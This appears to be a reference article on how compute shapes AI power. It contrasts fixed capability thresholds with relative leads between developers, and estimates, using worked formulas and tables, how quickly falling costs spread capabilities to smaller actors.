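# Capability thresholds and relative leads: two ways to judge the power that computing capacity gives in AI

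## Two meanings of power from computing capacity

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It consists physically of specialised chips in data centres, and people measure it in arithmetic operations or in money. Governments now treat it as a strategic good. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and the European Union attaches legal duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Such policies rest on the belief that compute gives power, which can mean either being ahead of rivals or having a model that can do some particular thing, such as help a novice make a pathogen. In the second case, it matters little how good anyone else's model is.

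Two claims about compute seem to contradict each other. The first is that cheap training has made compute unimportant. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption that a country can hold a lasting lead in AI. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 matched OpenAI's o1 model for a reported $6 million in training costs, compared with roughly $100 million in the United States. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) goes further, arguing that returns to compute diminish so strongly that even a company whose models grow exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage.

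The other claim is that compute still determines who leads. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their training compute and their score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the best models of the period, higher compute explains 80 to 90% of the differences in performance, and the compute used to train the top scorer grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. On a set of hard mathematics problems, higher compute explains about three quarters of the differences.

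The same dataset also supports the claim that reaching a given level of performance takes less compute over time. The smallest amount of compute with which a major developer reached a fixed, modest score (15%, after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold. The two findings are compatible, because the 80 to 90% figure concerns who has the best model, while the 50-fold fall concerns the compute needed to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. A developer may match an old result with a fiftieth of the compute it once took and still have no prospect of building the best current model.

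### What compute buys

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. For a language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The developer uses this compute once per model. Running the finished model, called inference, uses further compute for every answer, and uses more when the model works longer on a problem or when many copies run at once.

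Language models learn by predicting text. Their errors are usually measured by loss, which Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* describes as how far a model's predictions were from reality. Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, but each further step takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* puts the training compute for three generations of OpenAI's models at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Each new generation was a perceptible leap and took about 70 times as much compute as the one before.

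As a rule of thumb, then, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability ≈ a + k · log₁₀(compute)

Here a and k are constants. Multiplying compute by ten adds k from any starting point, while adding a fixed number of operations helps less as the total grows. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, a tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that answers half the questions correctly would rise to about 69% after one tenfold increase and about 83% after two.

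Computing capacity is only a rough guide to a model's capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that more compute brings predictable improvements in loss and, to a lesser extent, in performance on practical tasks. Models trained with similar amounts of compute also vary widely in performance. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

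A given level of capability gets cheaper to reach over time because hardware prices fall and algorithmic efficiency rises. Lower prices mean a dollar buys more operations, while better methods or data produce more capability from the same number of operations. To compare runs from different years, researchers multiply training compute by the efficiency gain since a reference date and call the product effective compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that methods shared across the field increased efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. By that estimate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2024 had an effective compute of 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to early 2023.

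The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time. Many actors behind the frontier never train large models themselves. They download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run or modify it on their own hardware. Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model in July 2023.

### Power as a lead over rivals

In some activities, people benefit only from being better than their opponents. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of algorithmic trading, where a marginal speed advantage lets one trader exploit a tiny market inefficiency before the others. The same is true of litigation, where lawyers try to defeat the other side's argument, and entertainment, where producers compete for a fixed amount of attention. It is also true of military rivalry, where the value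 of a missile's guidance system depends on the jamming it meets. The total value at stake can grow, as when better models expand a market, but a small advantage can still bring a disproportionate share of it.

The Bradley–Terry model, which is used to rate players of games, makes the idea exact. In the model, each player i has a strength γᵢ and beats player j with probability γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). Suppose that two chess engines have strengths 3 and 1, a human champion has strength 5, and no game ends in a draw. The better engine wins 75% of its games against the weaker one, and both engines usually lose to the champion. If improved methods multiply the strength of both engines by ten, the better engine still wins 75% of the games between them, because 30 / (30 + 10) equals 3 / (3 + 1). But the better engine now beats the champion 86% of the time, and the weaker engine does so 67% of the time.

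Shared progress has carried both engines past a fixed threshold without changing the lead between them. The same thing happened in real chess. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. The size of the computer no longer matters to somebody who wants to beat humans, but it may still matter a good deal to somebody who wants to beat other engines.

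Analysts state a relative lead as a ratio of effective compute, a gap in scores or a number of months. For leads measured in months, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and remain ahead. The two differ whenever the follower moves faster or slower than the leader did. For example, a follower that learns from the leader's work might need five months to make the same progress that took the leader nine.

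### Power as a level reached

A capability threshold is a fixed level of ability that matters regardless of what rivals can do. For example, a model that can guide a novice through the difficult steps of making a pathogen can do so just as well after a competitor releases a better model.

AI companies use such thresholds in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which a model reaches the "critical" level if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor to develop and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. This definition does not compare the model with others. As Fogelson and colleagues argue, most of the harm from dangers of this type may come when a model crosses the threshold, and improvements beyond it matter much less.

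The distinction between capability thresholds and relative leads is partly a simplification. Pilz and colleagues observe that most thresholds are gradual, with ability rising quickly over some range of compute rather than jumping at a single point. Some forms of misuse also involve both kinds of power. Reproducing a known software vulnerability is a threshold that a model either meets or doesn't, but how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast, and whether the attack adapts to active defenders all depend on how good the attacker's tools are compared with the defence.

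A compute threshold, by contrast, is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP for models that may carry systemic risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) starts from the concern that more capable models could aid cyberattacks or weapons development and may have dangerous capabilities as yet unobserved. Compute is an attractive stand-in for capability because a developer can calculate the number of operations in a training run beforehand, but can observe a model's abilities only once the model exists.

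Compute can fail as a stand-in for ability in several ways. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether any particular amount of compute changes a model's risk profile at all. Specialised models give some reason to doubt it. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth or less of what GPT-3 took, yet Pilz and colleagues warn that biological design tools of that kind could play a crucial role in weapons development. *Small models, big threats* (2026) adds that developers can now move abilities from large systems into compact ones that run on consumer devices, for instance by storing parameters at lower precision or by giving a small model more compute when it is used. Algorithmic efficiency also keeps rising, so a fixed number of operations corresponds to a higher level of ability each year.

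### How the distinction took shape

The idea began with work on data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) examined the intuition that AI firms with huge datasets would lose their protection once models could learn from fewer examples, and found it only partially correct. Better data efficiency lets more actors reach a given level of performance, but it also improves the performance each actor gets from the data it has. If everyone can use the same algorithms, competitors keep the same ranking, so the outcome does not change in a market where only first place counts.

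Their reasoning about misuse concerned levels of capability. A technique for faking video would disrupt little if it needed thousands of hours of footage, but one system they cite worked from as few as 32 frames. They did not conclude that misuse must grow, because defenders gain from the same efficiency and the outcome depends on which side gains more.

In a 2023 working paper, Pilz and colleagues extended the argument from data to compute, with full credit to the earlier work. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published a shorter version in April 2025. Their main addition was the argument that the largest investors in compute will probably reach dangerous capabilities first, and that falling costs will then make these capabilities available to smaller companies and eventually to individuals, even if the first developer never shares its model. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency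 Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary for a wider audience, Heim and Pilz stress that this spread need not weaken the leaders' position, because the leaders may advance the frontier faster than groups with few resources can catch up.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner used this distinction to judge policies. She was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters and building safeguards into models. Toner separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". To follow progress at the frontier, a government can concentrate on the few largest and most expensive systems. But to stop anyone from using AI to engineer smallpox in a garage, it must restrict a certain level of ability,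 which keeps getting cheaper to reach after someone first reaches it. By the same reasoning, export controls on chips are useless for stopping a person with eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many actors can build a world-class computing cluster.

Toner imagines a world in which advances in nuclear technology keep lowering the amount of uranium, and the level of enrichment, that a tactical nuclear weapon requires. At first, inspectors need only watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Later, the traces of uranium in ordinary soil are enough, and anyone with a big enough plot of land becomes a suspect. Inspections become more invasive and less effective. Real nuclear technology has not developed this way, which is one reason controls on nuclear material have remained workable. In AI, however, Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class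 cluster often runs on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

The comparison is a strong argument against permanent controls that rely only on the scarcity of compute. It is weaker as a forecast of catastrophe, because a model, unlike uranium, is not the material of the weapon. Someone with an AI-written protocol for a pathogen still needs DNA, equipment and some skill with both, and better algorithms do not make those easier to obtain in the same way. Toner's alternative makes use of these remaining barriers. She would settle for delaying a capability's spread and use the time, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build defences such as the screening of DNA orders.

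Toner also reports an objection to this distinction. If defenders always have a better model than attackers, then perhaps only the lead matters, even for misuse. She grants that defending this way can work to some extent in some cases. It looks most doubtful in biology where, according to Pilz and colleagues, even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with a weaker one.

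The newest work asks how the choice of yardstick affects the answer. Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes all three authors of the *Meek Models* paper, compare a frontier developer whose effective compute grows by a factor b each year with a developer on a constant budget whose effective compute grows by a smaller factor a. (They count cheaper hardware as part of effective compute, since they start from budgets in dollars.) If both begin at C₀ and P(C) is the performance that compute C gives, the gap after t years is

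P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

For any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%, this gap eventually shrinks to zero. If performance is the logarithm of compute, the gap equals t · log(b/a) and widens every year. Both measures can describe the same models. An engineer who wants reliable code for tasks of a few hours will see less and less difference between cheap and expensive models, while a colleague who wants to delegate ever longer tasks will keep noticing it. Tucker and colleagues had already observed that a ceiling can mislead. A system with a 99% success rate completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, compared with 999 at a 99.9% success rate.

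This mathematics does not cover rewards that depend on rank. The frontier model always keeps some advantage, perhaps a tiny one, so its owner will still win contests that reward only the winner. The convergence that Gundlach and colleagues predict would therefore not by itself end the largest spender's power in trading or in court. It would do so only where chance affects the result, because the leader's probability of winning then approaches one half as the two competing models become alike.

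## A simple model of what cheaper training changes

Pilz and colleagues based their argument about falling costs and lasting leads on a small formal model. With a few added numbers, the model also gives a rough estimate of how long a lead lasts and how long a small actor must wait for a given capability.

### From money to performance

In the model, an actor spends an amount of money i on training compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations b the money buys:

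b = fₕ(i)

The available algorithms then determine what performance p those operations produce:

p = fₐ(b)

Putting the first function inside the second gives performance as a function of money:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Suppose a dollar buys 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $2 million. If chip prices halve, the same run costs $1 million. If researchers also find a method that needs half as many FLOP, an equally good model costs $500,000. The first saving comes from a change in fₕ and the second from a change in fₐ. Pilz and colleagues assume that both functions improve over time, so a constant budget buys better performance each year.

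Performance here means a direct measurement, such as an AI system's error in predicting text it was not trained on. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capability, which is what a system can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. In their model, a system has a given capability once its performance passes a certain level.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The model is a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. The curve rises because more money buys better performance. When chips get cheaper or methods improve, the whole curve moves.

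At a fixed height on the graph, the curve has moved to the left, so the same performance now costs less and more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this access effect with image recognition. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

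An actor who spends the same as last year now gets a better model, because the curve has moved up. This is the performance effect. It applies to the largest spender as much as to anyone else, so cheaper training alone does not remove a leader's advantage.

Tucker and colleagues, who first described the two effects for data, showed that they normally occur together. Suppose a new method makes any amount x of data as useful as some larger amount h(x) used to be. An actor with x then gets the performance that once required h(x), so performance rises. If h is continuous, some amount smaller than x is now as useful as x used to be, so an actor can reach the old performance with less data. The same argument applies to compute.

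Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is an exception. It can make an existing level of performance much cheaper, but the stronger model must already exist. In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the author points out that a developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to get a more capable model from another 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation therefore gives followers the access effect without giving the leader a matching performance effect.

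The effect on a lead also depends on how efficiency improves. Tucker and colleagues considered one version in which better methods act like a fixed amount of extra data for everyone, and another in which they multiply whatever data each actor has. If two actors have 10 units and 1 unit, adding 9 units to each leaves them with 19 and 10, and the larger actor's advantage shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold. Multiplying both by ten gives them the equivalent of 100 and 10, so the advantage is still tenfold. Most estimates of algorithmic progress take the second form, since they express progress as a factor per year.

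### Three actors and Capability X

Pilz and colleagues apply the model to three kinds of actor. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a big company that adds AI tools to its products, spends a good deal but does not try to lead. A compute-limited actor might be an individual, an academic group or a small collaborative project. All three want some "Capability X", which requires a certain level of performance.

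At time 0, nobody can afford to train a model with Capability X. By time 1, efficiency has improved enough for the large investor to train one without spending more. The secondary actor and the individual also have better models by then, but theirs still lack Capability X. The secondary actor reaches it at time 2 and the individual at time 3. By then the large investor has far more capable models and may already have found a harder Capability Y, which the others will also have to wait for.

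Between times 1 and 2, the large investor has little competition, or even a monopoly, in anything that needs Capability X. After time 2, the secondary actor can offer a product, but its rival's models are better overall. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller companies to specialise as a result. They mention models for finance and coding assistance that did worse than GPT-4 on broad tests but better in their own niche. When individuals get access, the range of uses may widen considerably, because individuals have more varied interests than companies. If Capability X is dangerous, that variety also makes it more likely that someone will misuse it.

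In this account, the leader keeps its power over rivals through all three stages but loses its exclusive hold on Capability X at time 2. The graphs are illustrations without dates, so the account doesn't specify whether the individual waits eighteen months or ten years.

### How long a lead lasts

The calculation from this point on, including the redistribution example, is this reference's own. It uses the rule of thumb that capability rises with the logarithm of compute, with effective compute in place of raw operations:

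capability = a + k · log₁₀(effective compute)

Some data support this form. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and finds that scores on this scale rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

Suppose a follower trains with C operations and a leader with R times as many. Their budgets stay fixed, and efficiency multiplies by g every year for both. After t years, the follower's effective compute is C · gᵗ and the leader's is R · C · gᵗ. The ratio between them is still R because gᵗ cancels, so the gap in capability stays at k · log₁₀ R.

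The lead in time is the number of years L that the follower needs to reach the leader's present level:

C · gᵗ⁺ᴸ = R · C · gᵗ

Dividing both sides by C · gᵗ leaves gᴸ = R, and therefore

L = ln R / ln g

The lag therefore depends on g, but the ratio and the capability gap do not. If two cars a kilometre apart on a motorway speed up by the same amount, they stay a kilometre apart, but the second car passes any given bridge sooner after the first. Here log R is the distance between the cars and log g is their speed.

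Estimates of g vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a set performance halved about every eight months, or a factor of roughly 3 a year. The author's personal best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter post is 10. One averaging method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 60, although the post's author expects about 20. The table shows how far a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lags at three of these rates. The last column gives the compute ratio a leader would need to stay two years ahead.

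| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Lag when R = 10 | Ratio needed for a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 9 |
| 10 | 12 months | 100 |
| 60 | 7 months | 3,600 |

Faster progress therefore shortens the leader's lead in months, even if the ratio of its compute to its rival's stays the same. A government that wants to keep its companies two years ahead would need nine times its rival's compute at the slowest of these rates, which might be feasible. At the fastest rate it would need 3,600 times as much, and it is hard to see how any chip policy could achieve that against a large country.

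These figures treat budgets as fixed numbers of operations. A budget fixed in dollars also buys more operations as chips get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of operations per dollar about every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year. Including this factor raises the slowest rate from 3 to about 4.2 and shortens the lag from 25 to 19 months. The lag shortens less at the higher rates.

On the *Rosetta Stone* capability scale, a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 0.39 units, somewhat more than a third of the roughly 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This figure uses the average slope that Ho and colleagues estimated from three families of Llama models. The slopes differ a good deal between families, and the gap could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.46 units. At their central estimate of efficiency growth, about sixfold a year, the follower would need 15 to 16 months to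 close the gap.

### What depends on the measure and what does not

The logarithm affects the gap in capability but not the lag. Deriving the lag requires assuming only that both actors reach a given capability at the same effective compute, so any measure of capability that keeps rising with effective compute gives the same number of months. This helps because people disagree much more about how to measure capability than about what it means to be a year behind.

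METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats this horizon as a function of effective training compute. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion between their scale and METR's results, by which a tenfold advantage in compute makes the horizon about four times as long. When the follower's models can handle one-hour tasks, the leader's can handle four-hour tasks, and when the follower later reaches ten hours, the leader reaches forty.

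The difference between them has grown from three hours to thirty, while the capability gap on the logarithmic scale and the lag in months have stayed the same. On a test of one-hour tasks, the same two developers would appear to converge, since both would eventually complete nearly all of them. The choice of measure therefore matters even when the ratio of compute is constant, not only when the frontier developer's budget keeps growing, as it does in the comparison by Fogelson and colleagues.

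The formula gives the calendar lag. In this simple model, the follower would take the same amount of time to catch up if the leader halted, because the follower's efficiency keeps improving at the same rate. The two times differ if the follower's improvements depend on the leader's work. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives an illustrative case in which a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's earlier progress came from the leader's ideas.

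### Waiting for a threshold

The same reasoning gives the date at which an actor crosses a fixed threshold. If a capability now costs M times an actor's budget, that actor can afford it once efficiency has improved by a factor of M. The wait in years is

T = ln M / ln g

If a capability costs 1,000 times a small actor's budget when it first appears, that actor can afford it after about 6.3 years at g = 3, 3 years at g = 10 and 1.7 years at g = 60. The uncertainty about g is therefore a serious problem for anyone planning defences. Six years might be enough to pass a law on screening DNA orders and equip the companies that have to comply, but 20 months probably would not be.

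This formula gives the time at which each of Pilz and colleagues' three actors reaches a given capability. Suppose the large investor has a budget of 1,000 units, the secondary actor 100 and the individual 1, and the large investor has just reached Capability X. At g = 10, the secondary actor reaches it after one year and the individual after three. By then, the large investor has a thousand times the effective compute that Capability X requires. The individual now has whatever power comes from Capability X itself, but is exactly as far behind the large investor as before.

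For any threshold, the time between two actors' arrivals is ln R / ln g, which is the same as the lag between them. A leader who is twelve months ahead therefore has each new capability for twelve months before the rival does. The two kinds of power differ once the rival reaches a capability. The leader still has its lead and will have exclusive use of the next capability for another twelve months, but a government that wanted to keep the first capability from the rival has already failed.

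Even large restrictions on compute delay a small actor only modestly. Each tenfold cut to its budget postpones its arrival by one year at g = 10, and by only seven months at g = 60.

### Giving the follower more compute

The same formula determines both the lead and the spread of capabilities, so a policy aimed at one may affect the other. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and efficiency grows tenfold a year. The follower is then 12 months behind. A government or investor that dislikes this concentration builds a data centre for the follower, which raises its compute fivefold, to 50 units.

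The ratio falls from 10 to 2, and the lag falls from 12 months to ln 2 / ln 10 = 0.30 years, or 3.6 months. The follower also reaches each remaining threshold 8.4 months sooner. For a useful capability, such as help with drug discovery, this is simply a benefit. For help with a pathogen, it means that a second actor gets the capability 8.4 months earlier and everyone else has 8.4 months less to prepare. The same act both narrows the lead and speeds up diffusion, however it is described.

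Other ways of changing the ratio have different side effects. In the table, all changes in arrival are relative to leaving both budgets alone.

| Change at g = 10 | New ratio | New lag | Leader's arrival at each threshold | Follower's arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's compute multiplied by 5 | 2 | 3.6 months | unchanged | 8.4 months sooner |
| 40 of the leader's 100 units moved to the follower | 1.2 | 1 month | 2.7 months later | 8.4 months sooner |
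| Leader's compute divided by 5 | 2 | 3.6 months | 8.4 months later | unchanged |
| Follower's compute divided by 5 | 50 | 20.4 months | unchanged | 8.4 months later |

Reducing the leader's compute narrows the lead as much as increasing the follower's, but it delays the first appearance of each new capability without bringing any capability to the follower sooner. Someone who worries about both concentration and misuse therefore has a reason to prefer limits on the leader over subsidies for the follower, though limits also delay every benefit of the leader's models. A successful export control, shown in the last row, delays the follower's access to each capability and widens the lead to the same extent.

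A different g would change the lags in months but not their proportions. Multiplying the follower's compute by five always removes about 70% of the lag that comes with a tenfold ratio. At g = 3, the lag falls from about 25 months to 7.6, and the follower crosses each threshold 17.6 months sooner. At g = 60, the lag falls from about 7 months to 2, and the follower gains less than five months. Moving compute therefore gains or loses less time for anyone when efficiency improves faster.

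### The assumptions

Pilz and colleagues state three assumptions for their example: actors keep their investment constant, have equal access to efficiency improvements, and use only models they train themselves. The calculation of a constant capability gap requires a fourth assumption, that capability has no ceiling.

Constant budgets are unrealistic for the leaders. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years earlier. If a leader's budget grows faster than a follower's, R grows too and the lag lengthens. But a small actor with a constant budget waits just as long as before, because the formula for its wait does not include the leader's budget.

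The assumption that all developers have equal access to new methods was closer to the truth when developers published them. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still spread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that this can happen when researchers gossip, change employers, or reconstruct a rival's innovation from public information. A follower that gets each improvement late is further behind than its compute alone would imply.

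Two actors with equal access to a method may also gain unequally from it. The calculation applies one factor g to runs of every size. Ho and colleagues make the same assumption in their *Rosetta Stone* estimate because they lack the data to test it. If improvements help large runs more, the ratio of effective compute grows even when both actors use identical methods. Distillation tends to do the opposite, because it reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities without extending the frontier. An estimate such as MIRI's, which concerns catching up to levels that somebody else has reached, may therefore describe a follower's progress better than a leader's. In that case the formulas still give the follower's wait for the leader's present level, but the ratio of their effective compute no longer stays at R.

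The value of g also depends on how much compute people have. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic progress as dependent on the compute that developers use for experiments. If budgets stayed constant, g might therefore be lower than the value researchers measured while budgets were growing, and the waits might be longer.

The most important assumption for dangerous capabilities is that actors use only their own models. A small actor can rent access to a better model, download an open-weight one or steal the parameters. If a developer publishes a model's weights on the day the model first reaches Capability X, an actor with the hardware to run it has no wait, whatever the actor's training budget. The wait at g = 10 could therefore be at most three years, provided that the actor's budget does not shrink and it gets better methods on time.

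## How quickly a fixed capability becomes affordable

Nobody can observe g, the yearly gain in efficiency, directly. Researchers infer it from models that developers have already released.

The estimates range from 3 to 60 partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the gain that better methods bring to the most capable models. MIRI's post on catch-up progress separates the two because measuring them requires different evidence. Researchers can measure catch-up progress with only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure frontier progress, they would need to know how well a very large model built with old methods would have performed, and usually nobody built one. Instead, they commonly train small models of several sizes with the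 old methods and extrapolate.

Catch-up may well be faster, because followers can use distillation and know from the first model that the effort can succeed. The catch-up rate is also the one that matters for an individual waiting for Capability X.

### Lines through the cheapest models

The simplest way to measure catch-up starts with a score on some test. A researcher finds the first model that reached the score, and then every later model that reached it with less training compute than any model before. The researcher fits a straight line to the logarithm of these record holders' compute:

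log₁₀ F = c − s · t

Here F is the least training compute any model has needed so far to reach the capability, t is the time in years and c is a constant. The slope s gives the yearly improvement, g = 10ˢ. A slope of 1 means the required compute falls tenfold a year, and a slope of 0.5 means about threefold.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how much the training compute needed for a given capability can fall. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eleventh as much. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 46 a year.

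For MIRI's post, the researcher Aaron Scher drew such lines for models released between 2023 and 2025, using scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten widely used benchmarks. On the median line, compute fell by a factor of 16 a year. The weighted average, which gave more weight to score levels with more record holders, was a factor of about 60 a year.

The lines for individual scores fall at very different rates. At a score of 50, the required compute halved each year, while at a score of 45 it fell 30,000-fold a year. The line for 45 begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and released in February 2025. A week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell in the same score bracket and had taken about a tenth of the compute. The gap arose because xAI had used an unusual amount of compute for the result it got, not because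 training had become ten times as efficient in a week. Grok 3 explains only part of the slope, since the line still falls about 3,000-fold a year without it.

Ho and colleagues give an even stranger case from their own data. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. If that were a month's progress, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

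Scher tested how much such compute-heavy models affect the result by removing two of them, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16, which makes the median the better summary. However, the median is still based on short periods. At scores of 30, 35 and 40, where the lines fall 17- to 26-fold a year, less than nine months separate the first record holder from the last. Along the line for a score of 30, compute fell about sevenfold in that time, and the yearly figure assumes that it would have kept falling at the same pace.

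### Separating better methods from more compute

The main method of Ho and colleagues does not require models with equal scores. They describe the capability C of each model by its training compute F and a term b for the quality of its methods and data:

C = k · ln F + b

To find k, which again measures what extra compute adds, they used families of models that one developer had trained with the same methods and data at different sizes. Within a family b stays the same, so any difference in capability comes from compute. With k known, they could calculate b for every other model and measure how much it rose each year among the most capable ones. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reduce ln F by Δb / k and still reach the same capability. The yearly fall in compute is therefore

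g = exp(Δb / k)

Their averages were k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6 a year.

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models in the three Llama families. The first two families gave yearly factors of 5 and 4. Llama 3.1 gave 20 because extra compute added less capability in that family, so better methods must have contributed more of the progress. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different, but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

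When Ho and colleagues instead estimated k from all models at once, the factor for the most capable models fell to 2.7 a year. They expect this figure to be too low, since later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and a single line through all of them attributes some of the gains from methods to compute. A regression that included each model's release date gave 20, but it also has difficulty separating the effects of compute and methods, because the two improved together. Lines through the cheapest models gave a median of 10, with individual results from 2 to 400. Ho and colleagues consider these lines less reliable than their main method and put them in an appendix. Scher disagrees, partly because the lines use more models than the twelve that determine k in the main method.

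### The estimates side by side

| Source | Models covered | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023, pre-training only | Statistical model | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, k from three Llama families | Statistical model | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, measurement | 2023–2025 | Lines through the cheapest models | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted) | 2 to 30,000 for single lines |
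| MIRI, forecast for the next year | – | Scher's judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI newsletter | – | Author's judgement, all training included | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are of different kinds. The first is a 95% interval from a later recalculation and is wider than the original. The second combines results from different model families, and the two judgements have 80% intervals.

The oldest estimate, a factor of 3 a year, covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add much more post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. An estimate that leaves out such gains will be too low for recent models. But post-training may not explain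 the whole difference between the estimates, because one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) includes some post-training and also comes to a factor of 3 a year.

A yearly factor of 10 is a reasonable working figure if one also considers its interval. The Epoch AI newsletter says that the guess might change from one day to the next. Suppose a model costs $20 million to train today. After three years, an equally capable model would cost $20,000 at a factor of 10, $2.5 million at a factor of 2, and $160 at a factor of 50. The last figure is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to extend a rate far beyond the year or two over which researchers measured it.

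### Objections to the numbers

Lines drawn through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute are more sensitive to underestimates of compute than to overestimates. An underestimate may make a model a false record holder and steepen the line, while an overestimate usually changes nothing unless the model was the first to reach its level. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200 a year because a database contained wrong figures for a couple of models. Companies also keep the compute of many important models secret. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and may well have taken less compute, but it could not be included without an estimate. If it did take less, including it would have made the line start lower and fall less steeply.

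Developers also tune models to benchmarks. A newer model that needs less compute may then match an older one on the test but do worse in ordinary use, which makes the fall in compute look larger than it is. The Epoch AI newsletter treats this as a reason for only slightly more doubt, since models carry much of what they learn over to other tasks. The choice of tests can also exaggerate progress. An index that includes long tasks with software tools puts a 2023 model at a disadvantage, because hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023.

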